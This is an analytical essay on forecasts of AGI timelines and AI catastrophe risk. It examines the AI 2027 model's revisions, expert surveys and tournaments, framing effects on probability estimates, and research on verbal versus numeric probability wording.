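If this trend held, AI would pass every possible time horizon by December 2028, so the date would hardly depend on whether a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of a month and a half or ten years. Lifland's sixteen doublings would finish in spring 2028, three years sooner than at the steady pace. The full model varied these inputs and made other adjustments, but much of the case for an early date depended on a judgement about the shape of a curve with few data points.

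The other method estimates when AI will master a test of research tasks, then adds the time it will take to go from passing the test to doing real work. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, the FutureSearch forecasters accept the list of remaining gaps but expect them to take longer to close. They thought learning to handle large codebases would take 11 months at the 2024 rate of progress, while Lifland and Jurkovic both estimated 3. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that such a list is always incomplete, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. One of the modellers agreed that this was a reason for caution.

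Some of the criticism led to corrections. A month after publication, Lifland's revised models moved one median from 2027 to 2029 and the other from 2028 to 2030. A pseudonymous blogger then found more mistakes, and the team paid him a $500 bounty, though they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They later found a bug in how the code estimated AI's contribution to its own development. In their example, halfway between a 1.1-fold and an 8.5-fold speed-up, the code used 3.06 instead of 1.87. The bug had made the median about nine months too early. A critic could find errors like these because the team had published its model rather than just a statement that AGI was coming soon.

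### How the date travelled

Few readers saw the intervals. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) note that *AI 2027* doesn't claim everything in it will happen that year, but their table of experts' AGI predictions lists only "2027" for Kokotajlo and his co-authors. Other rows give ranges, such as 2030–2035 for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the table doesn't distinguish medians from modes. Anyone who copies the table will attribute to Kokotajlo and his co-authors a prediction they never made.

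The forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The table shows the medians for AGI, which the team defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
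| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

These changes had different causes. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median date for full coding automation three to five years later than the April 2025 model had, mainly because the team improved how it modelled AI's help with AI research. Little of that shift came from new evidence. The April 2026 revision mostly did reflect new evidence. AI models were improving at coding faster than the team had expected, and Kokotajlo was impressed by a new one, Claude Opus 4.6.

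The press reported the later dates as a retreat. *The Guardian*'s headline was that a leading expert "delays timeline" for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and the magazine *Inc.* wrongly claimed that Kokotajlo had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027". In the scenario, AI doesn't turn on people until about 2030, and the team never confidently predicted AGI for 2027. The AI Futures Project complained that several articles compared its old mode with a new median or a new model result. From median to median, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by about two and a half years, and measuring from the scenario's 2027 instead adds another year. Some articles also attributed to him a date on the project's website that came from Lifland's assumptions. The team admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently.

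In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI's contribution. They calculated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They used the new date to argue for an urgent pause or slowdown.

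### Whether revisions damage credibility

A forecaster's median can move later even if she learns nothing about AI. If the forecaster in the first table reaches the end of 2027 without AGI, she must drop the 22% probability she gave to 2026 and 2027. Half of the remaining probability lies before mid-2034, so her median moves from 2030 to 2034. A journalist would see this as a failed prediction followed by an excuse, although she had always thought AGI would probably come after 2027.

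Repeated moves in one direction are a better reason for suspicion. Someone who expects to shorten her timelines next month should shorten them now, so a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way she will move next. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in all, compared with about four years for the later shift that made the headlines. The repeated moves suggest that he had been adjusting too slowly.

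The November revision has a different weakness. Three months earlier, the acceleration the team now inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. A sceptic could also say that the team wants a pause and so has a motive to find an early date. But they had published later dates throughout 2025, even though those dates weakened their case, which is some evidence of good faith.

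In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that planners prepare for a range of scenarios rather than optimise for one date. They also recommend deciding in advance what evidence would make planners reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. A plan made this way still works when a forecaster's median date moves by two years.

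### How dated forecasts have fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the measurable predictions for 2025 in their AI 2027 scenario and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. By August 2026 the team estimated 70–90%. The scenario overestimated the overall pace but underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

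Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of a wider group over 18 months. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, which its AI agents had found. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

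Some forecasts were accurate, and others expected progress too soon. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website that tracks "the loudest public predictions", had settled five by August 2026 and marked four as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The two scorecards conflict less than they seem to, because the Ledger picks bold claims, several of them by the company leaders whom Todd also found too optimistic, and marks a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss. Todd mostly compares numerical forecasts with results, which shows how far off each one was and in which direction.

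These scores are for benchmarks, revenue and other intermediate results. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI itself to calibrate on. A good record on FrontierMath is therefore only indirect support for an AGI date. That is still more support than a p(doom) can have, since nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of extinction. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, gives Anthropic some credit for committing to a date but puts the chance that the prediction is right at about 6%. Redwood also asks for intermediate predictions, so that people can start checking before the deadline.

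## Getting the estimate from surveys, tournaments and forecasting models

Most people who quote a probability of AI catastrophe borrow it from a survey of AI researchers, a forecasting tournament or, since September 2026, a group of AI systems that make forecasts, rather than working it out premise by premise. A borrowed figure seems less like one person's hunch, but it depends on who agreed to answer, what the question covered and the elicitation format, which is how the organisers ask for an estimate, such as a percentage, odds, a slider or ranges to tick.

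### The 2022 survey and its 10%

The research group AI Impacts runs the most quoted surveys. In summer 2022 it emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

In one question, researchers assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. The researchers were badly split, with 48% giving the worst outcome at least a 10% chance and 25% giving it zero.

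Smaller random groups also answered a direct question about extinction. One group estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another estimated how likely it was that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second figure should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be chance, since different people answered each version, or that the more specific story might have seemed more plausible. Chance is a poor explanation, because AI Impacts got the same two medians when it repeated both questions with far more people in 2023.

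The survey's 10% figure was repeated most widely. In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said in a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma" that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. Later that month they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari opened an essay in *The New York Times* by asking readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. The campaign group PauseAI used the same analogy with the survey's mean of 14%. AI Impacts lists ten publications that cited the survey, five of them in *The New York Times*.

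The plane comparison couldn't have been made from "many AI researchers are worried", so this episode is good evidence that a number makes a warning easier to repeat. It also shows that retelling can lose important details. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports how many people answered the question behind each median. The talk's claim comes from the question about losing control, which 162 people answered. Another 149 answered the more general question, where the median was half as high. The talk also left out the words about disempowerment, so a future in which people survive without power became one in which everybody dies. Some retellings presented the probability as a belief that extinction will happen, and a commenter on one such forum post objected that giving it a 10% chance isn't the same thing.

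The weakest of the objections is that only 162 people answered the question, which critics emphasized because the press usually gave the sample as more than 700. AI Impacts assigned the question at random, so those 162 people should resemble the other respondents, and the sampling error on "half" is about eight percentage points either way. The 83% of researchers who never replied are a bigger worry, because nobody knows what they would have said.

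### The larger survey of 2023

In autumn 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 authors from six publication venues, up from two in its previous survey. 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. The table shows their answers to four questions about the worst outcomes.

| Question | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
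| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The share of researchers who gave a probability of at least 10% ranges from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. A speaker can accurately say either "more than a third" or "about half". In his 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari chose "more than a third" and described the outcomes as being as bad as extinction, which is more careful wording than in the essay that used the plane comparison.

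The top row has the lowest mean, although one would expect it to have the highest, since it covers a wider range of disasters and assumes that the machines arrive. A likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so they could see the good ones too. For each of the other three questions, they gave only the probability of one frightening event.

Some press reports didn't even convey that researchers disagreed. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reported that, according to more than 1,500 researchers, there is a 5% chance of superhuman AI causing extinction. The 5% was the median answer, which means only that about half of them gave lower answers and half gave higher ones.

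The low response rate drew the most serious criticism. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, and that they may never have opened the survey but would have answered it differently. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so large numbers of sceptics can't have quit when they were asked about extinction. The groups that were less likely to reply also aren't all less worried about the risk. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average, and those who did reply gave higher estimates of the risk.

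Grace's best evidence comes from people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI, and their median was also 5%. This largely answers the objection that worried researchers produced the result. But it also means some of the 5% answers came from people who couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject and who spent about fifteen minutes on the whole survey. Researchers who find the topic silly could still be missing from the sample. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to participate and checking whether the answers change.

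She doesn't ask anyone to rely on the exact figures. The survey refutes the often-repeated claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, even if every estimate in it is a rough guess. "Thousands of AI researchers were asked, and most of them didn't rule it out" is a weaker claim than the one about the plane, but the data support it much better. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that speculation about the far future distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Better sampling wouldn't answer that complaint, which is about which questions are worth surveying.

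The same survey shows how much the question format affects timelines. Half the respondents were given a probability, such as 50%, and estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become that likely. The other half were given a number of years and estimated the probability. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. Wording mattered even more. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines outperforming people at every *task*, but in 2116 for automating every *occupation*. The two questions differed in other ways, but nothing about AI itself explains a gap of almost 70 years.

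AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In a July 2025 forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk asked for newer surveys that had also found a median near 5%, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. Anyone who looks only for similar results will find support for the 5% figure whether or not it is typical.

### The persuasion tournament

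The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants months to think about their forecasts, whereas a survey respondent spends a minute or two on each question. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They forecast alone, then in teams, and eventually the experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so FRI paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

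The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups were further apart on AI than on any other risk. Members of each group also disagreed widely. Excluding anyone who answered zero, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

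Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. This is some evidence against the idea that numbers persuade, since both sides could see each other's estimates and the reasons for them. But no group debated without numbers, so we can't isolate their effect. Participants also blamed the setting. One said that teams consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that feedback took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten their own reasoning. Another thought strong team identities had made people stubborn.

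FRI tried again with 22 people. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, a sceptical group gave 0.12%, and neither moved much toward the other. Much of this roughly 170-fold disagreement depended on the deadline and the definition. When FRI asked about the next thousand years, and counted very low wellbeing and large falls in population as well as extinction, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%.

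The 3% can't safely be quoted as the view of AI experts, or the 0.38% as the view of people who are good at forecasting. Only 29 AI experts answered, and they weren't a random sample. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that any expert willing to spend months debating extinction risks with strangers is unusually open to strange ideas. The organisers also gave everyone background material that included earlier experts' estimates where these existed, so some answers may have been anchored to them before the debate began.

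The superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody has shown that they are as accurate on forecasts to 2100. Partly for this reason, the tournament included some short-run questions. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. On a test of competition mathematics, the experts had given a 21.4% chance to the level AI reached, and the superforecasters 9.3%.

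These misses weaken the case for the 0.38% estimate, because the superforecasters who gave it also expected slow progress. They put only about a 20% chance on the philosopher Nick Bostrom declaring by 2050 that AGI exists. But the misses don't show that the experts' 3% is right. The most and least worried participants gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, so we can learn little from events in the 2020s about which of them is right about extinction. And when Good Judgment's superforecasters later assessed Carlsmith's premises, they thought dangerous systems would probably be feasible by 2070 but still put the total risk at 1%.

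This leads some readers to distrust every such figure. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* is by someone who normally trusts forecasting sites but couldn't find a combined estimate of existential risk that looked reliable. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that governments shouldn't base decisions on such estimates.

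### 5% or 1 in 15 million

FRI also surveyed college graduates from the general public. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. FRI then gave people the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

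FRI changed both the format and the examples, so the result can't show which mattered. FRI had two groups, but separating the two effects would require four.

| | No examples of rare events | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer in percentages** | 5% | No data |
| **Answer as "1 in X"** | No data | About 1 in 15 million |

The format alone could have a large effect. Asking for a percentage encourages people to answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may type 1, and 1% is 150,000 times as high as 1 in 15 million. In the "1 in X" format, whole numbers can express much smaller probabilities. A commenter on FRI's announcement added that people see odds in lotteries and percentages in election forecasts, so each format makes them think of a different kind of event.

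The examples could matter as much as the format. Anyone who feels that extinction is less likely than a death by lightning now has to write a number above 300,000. Another commenter thought the examples had the stronger influence and offered to bet on it. They proposed asking one group for percentages after showing it very rare events, and another for odds after showing it common ones, such as a coin landing tails. The examples would be the main cause if the first group gave the lower answers, and the format would be if the second group did.

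Mentioning lightning can anchor people's answers just as a scale from 0 to 100 can, so 1 in 15 million isn't necessarily closer to their real belief than the percentage they gave. Many of them probably had no number in mind until the survey asked for one. A claim such as "the public sees a 5% chance of human extinction" is therefore incomplete without the question format, and two polls that used different formats may get different results even if opinion is the same. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents called it somewhat or very likely that AI would end the human race. In FRI's percentage survey, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. YouGov set no deadline and had people choose between verbal options, so the two results could easily come from people with the same views.

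Nobody has repeated the experiment on AI researchers, so the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys might fall too. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that it would. Somebody whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to type a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and those answers are also unlikely to be mistaken attempts to express a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably compared AI with other unlikely dangers, gave estimates that were similar to those of other researchers or slightly higher.

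These are good reasons to think that researchers aren't simply misusing the percentage box, but they are weaker evidence that a list of rare events wouldn't change what researchers think. An FRI employee said the size of the effect had surprised the whole team, but expected it to be smaller for experts, who already had opinions, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If experts' answers fell by a factor of 1,000 instead of 750,000, a median of 5% would become 1 in 20,000, which few campaigners would publicize.

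### Newer expert panels

In November 2025, FRI announced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, respondents estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity over a five-year period. The experts' median estimate was 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

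FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives separate estimates for two levels of AI progress by 2030. The experts' median for 2100 is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant by then, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Two experts who disagree about the pace of progress can compare these figures directly.

LEAP also shows that the ranking of the groups depends on the size of the disaster. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Superforecasters have a reputation for worrying less about AI than experts do, but someone could cite them both to dismiss extinction risk and to argue for rules against smaller accidents.

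Even the organisers can misreport what a question asked. LEAP asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, but FRI first reported the answers as the chance that each description would come true. These can differ, because a forecaster who sees almost no chance of rapid progress may still expect a quarter of her colleagues to report it, if she thinks they always exaggerate. Comments under FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describe the mistake, which FRI corrected after readers complained.

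*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by MIT and the University of Queensland, produced much higher figures. It surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a "one-in-five chance" that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions.

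LEAP's experts gave only 0.3% to an AI catastrophe by 2030. The definitions explain part of the difference, because 10% of the world's population is more than 800 million people, while the figure in Axios is for harm that could kill millions. Asking about 24 risks one at a time may explain some of the rest. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were unrelated, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

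1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85%.

The risks overlap, so the true total would be lower, and it could be as low as 10% if either all of them happened or none did. Few of the experts would probably have given a total near 85% if the researchers had asked for one directly. A long list of separate ways for things to go wrong pushes the total up, which is the reverse of the problem with Carlsmith's premises.

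### AI systems as forecasters

In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. The first four models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, according to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, and the dashboard shows the median of the four. The models repeat this process every week, according to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

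The table compares AIRO's first forecasts with those of LEAP's experts. Both are for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least about a tenth of humanity.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

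For 2050 and 2100, the models give higher probabilities of catastrophe than the experts do, even when the experts assume rapid progress. FRI argues that the models' forecasts deserve attention because one model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill. Because models don't tire, FRI can also ask them hundreds of questions about how the risk changes under different conditions. Assuming that AI would improve faster over the next six months than each model had expected raised the forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42.

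ForecastBench can only score questions whose answers are already known, so despite the models' good results, nobody knows how well they can forecast 2100. The same is true of the superforecasters. The models' estimates for 2050 also differ, with Opus 5's at 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's at 7.5%, a fivefold gap that a headline figure of 6% doesn't show.

The four forecasts are also not independent. OpenAI made two of the models and Anthropic made the other two. All four have access to published surveys, tournaments and essays, so their estimates may partly repeat earlier ones. A writer who cites both LEAP and AIRO as separate evidence may be counting some of the same opinions twice.

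The announcement contains a kind of mistake that is common with these numbers. It attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, an estimate of a 25% chance of human *extinction* within the next few decades. In September 2025, Amodei had actually given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

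## Words or percentages, and what experiments on readers show

Someone with an estimate still has to choose how to word it. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance". General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and authorised the invasion, which failed. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the episode to introduce a large test of how much information is lost through vague wording.

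### What readers take "likely" to mean

The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined many studies in which people gave percentages for phrases such as "likely". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) lists some of the averages. "Likely" averaged 69%, "very likely" 85% and "almost certain" 86%, so people barely distinguished the last two. "Unlikely" averaged 16%, which is much further from 50% than "likely" is. A writer who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance and calls it "unlikely" may therefore leave readers thinking the risk is three times as high.

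Official definitions of probability phrases don't prevent misunderstanding if readers ignore them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a numerical range for each of its phrases. David Budescu and colleagues tested the phrases in 24 countries and found that people read them as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the range appeared in the sentence beside the phrase.

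Verbal scales are also too coarse for the dispute about AI. One scale used by US intelligence analysts divides the range from 0 to 100% equally among seven phrases. The lowest, "remote", runs from 0 to about 14%, so it would cover the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100, the AI researchers' usual median of 5% and the 12.3% that AI models gave for a catastrophe by 2100. People whose estimates differ by a factor of ten or more would have to use the same word.

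### Officials who read numbers

Many intelligence officials avoid percentages because they fear that numbers make guesses look scientific and leaders will act on them too readily. Friedman and colleagues tested this fear with fictional scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid. Half of the readers, chosen at random, saw every probability in words, and the rest saw percentages. Readers then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and for waiting until they had more information.

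| Readers | Scenarios | Effect of numbers on support for acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,458 people recruited online | All three | −0.45 |
| 208 officials at the National War College | All three | −0.10, which could easily be chance |
| 199 officials at Air University | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |

Giving readers numbers didn't make them rush into action. Among the Air University officials, support for waiting also rose, from 3.14 to 4.11. Both changes in that group are about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary, which is large for a change of wording.

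The apparent disagreement between the two groups of officials comes mostly from the scenarios. In the version of the hostage story that the Air University group read, numbers cut support by 0.92 points at the War College and by 0.98 online. In the military aid scenario, numbers hardly changed the War College officials' support. The effect is therefore well established for the hostage story but much less so for decisions in general.

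Another explanation, simpler than caution about numbers, is that readers may have taken the phrases to mean different percentages than the researchers did. The researchers converted each phrase to a percentage from the middle of its official range. The table applies Mosteller and Youtz's averages to the hostage story.

| Estimate in the story | Phrase | Usual reading of the phrase | Percentage in the numerical version |
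|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are in the compound | Likely | 69% | 65% |
| If so, soldiers can bring them out alive | Very likely | 85% | 80% |
| The enemy wounds or kills US soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid wounds or kills civilians | Unlikely | 16% | 35% |

Multiplying the top two rows gives a 59% chance of rescue for someone reading the phrases and 52% for someone reading the percentages. The risk to civilians is more than twice as high in the percentage version. Readers of that version may have been less keen on the mission because it sounded worse. The researchers showed readers of the phrases a scale with all seven in order, which may have reduced the difference, but the scale had no percentages.

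If numbers do make people cautious, their effect in an AI warning would depend on which action the reader considers risky. Caution might lead a reader to delay a company's release of a dangerous model, but it might also lead a reader to delay a costly new law.

### Writers who produce numbers

The same researchers found a disadvantage for people who have to come up with the number themselves. They asked the War College officials and another 1,561 people online to estimate the chances that each of 35 statements about world affairs was true, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. They randomly assigned half to answer in percentages and the rest to choose from the seven phrases. They scored the answers by squared error, so lower scores are better. A probability of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the statement is true and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is false.

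People who answered in percentages did worse, by 14% among the officials and 11% online. They strayed further from 50%, by an average of 26 percentage points among the officials, compared with 19 for the officials who used phrases. A made-up example shows why this hurts. Suppose somebody says "95%" about statements that are true 80% of the time. The average error is

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² ≈ 0.18,

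while saying "80%" would give 0.16. The extra certainty makes the score about 14% worse, which happens to match the gap among the officials.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had to assign each phrase a number before they could score it. When they used Mosteller and Youtz's averages instead of their own method, the gap fell to 6% among officials and 4% among online participants. The gap also came mainly from the worst forecasters. In the better half of each group, the researchers found no significant difference between phrases and percentages. They suspect that training would remove much of the problem, since an hour of training has reduced overconfidence in other studies.

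Friedman, Baker and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about numbers, using data from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, rounded them into a few broad categories and scored them again. Seven categories represent the intelligence phrases, three represent "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two represent expressions such as "we judge", which convey only that something is more likely than not. The table shows how much rounding increased the squared error on the median question.

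| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters lose the most accuracy when their estimates are rounded into categories, because their errors are so small before rounding. If one of them gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. With three categories, the 2% becomes 16.7%, the middle of the lowest category, and the error becomes 0.028, about 70 times as large. For untrained people working alone, seven phrases do almost as well as percentages.

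The two studies are compatible. To compare phrases and percentages fairly, the 2017 experimenters rounded the percentages into the same seven categories before scoring them, which removed any benefit from finer detail. The tournament analysis measures that benefit, but all its forecasters gave percentages, so it can't show whether they would have been less overconfident with phrases. Giving percentages seems to lead weak forecasters to extreme answers, while good forecasters use them to convey detail that a phrase would lose.

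This supports asking skilled forecasters for numbers on questions that will soon have answers. It offers less support for stating a p(doom). Forecasters in the tournament made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and nobody can yet tell which forecasters of human extinction are more accurate.

### Exact figures and trust in the speaker

*Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people think a speaker is more confident when the speaker's estimate is more exact. A writer who multiplies the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises and reports "5.1%" may therefore sound surer than one who reports "about 5%" from the same guesses.

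Speakers seem to lose little credibility by admitting uncertainty if they do it with numbers. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about uncertain events and rated the advice or chose between advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability or a range. When they had to choose, they tended to prefer uncertain advice to certain advice.

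*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports a similar result from five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Telling readers that a figure was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source, and most of the reduction came from uncertainty expressed in words.

On this evidence, "about 10%, though 2% or 30% wouldn't surprise me" should do less damage to a speaker's credibility than "I'm not sure, but it could be serious". But the studies used ordinary topics, such as sports results and unemployment, where readers accept that someone could have worked out a figure. A listener who doubts that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction may not trust the range either.

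### A poll with eleven arguments

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, describes four rounds of polling that tested arguments about AI on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated it and gave a new estimate. Before reading, the mean estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

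The arguments had little effect. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. The arguments that raised estimates most were about people misusing the power AI gives them, AI speeding up the invention of other dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for humans to control. The argument from expert opinion did worst, though advocates often use it in public.

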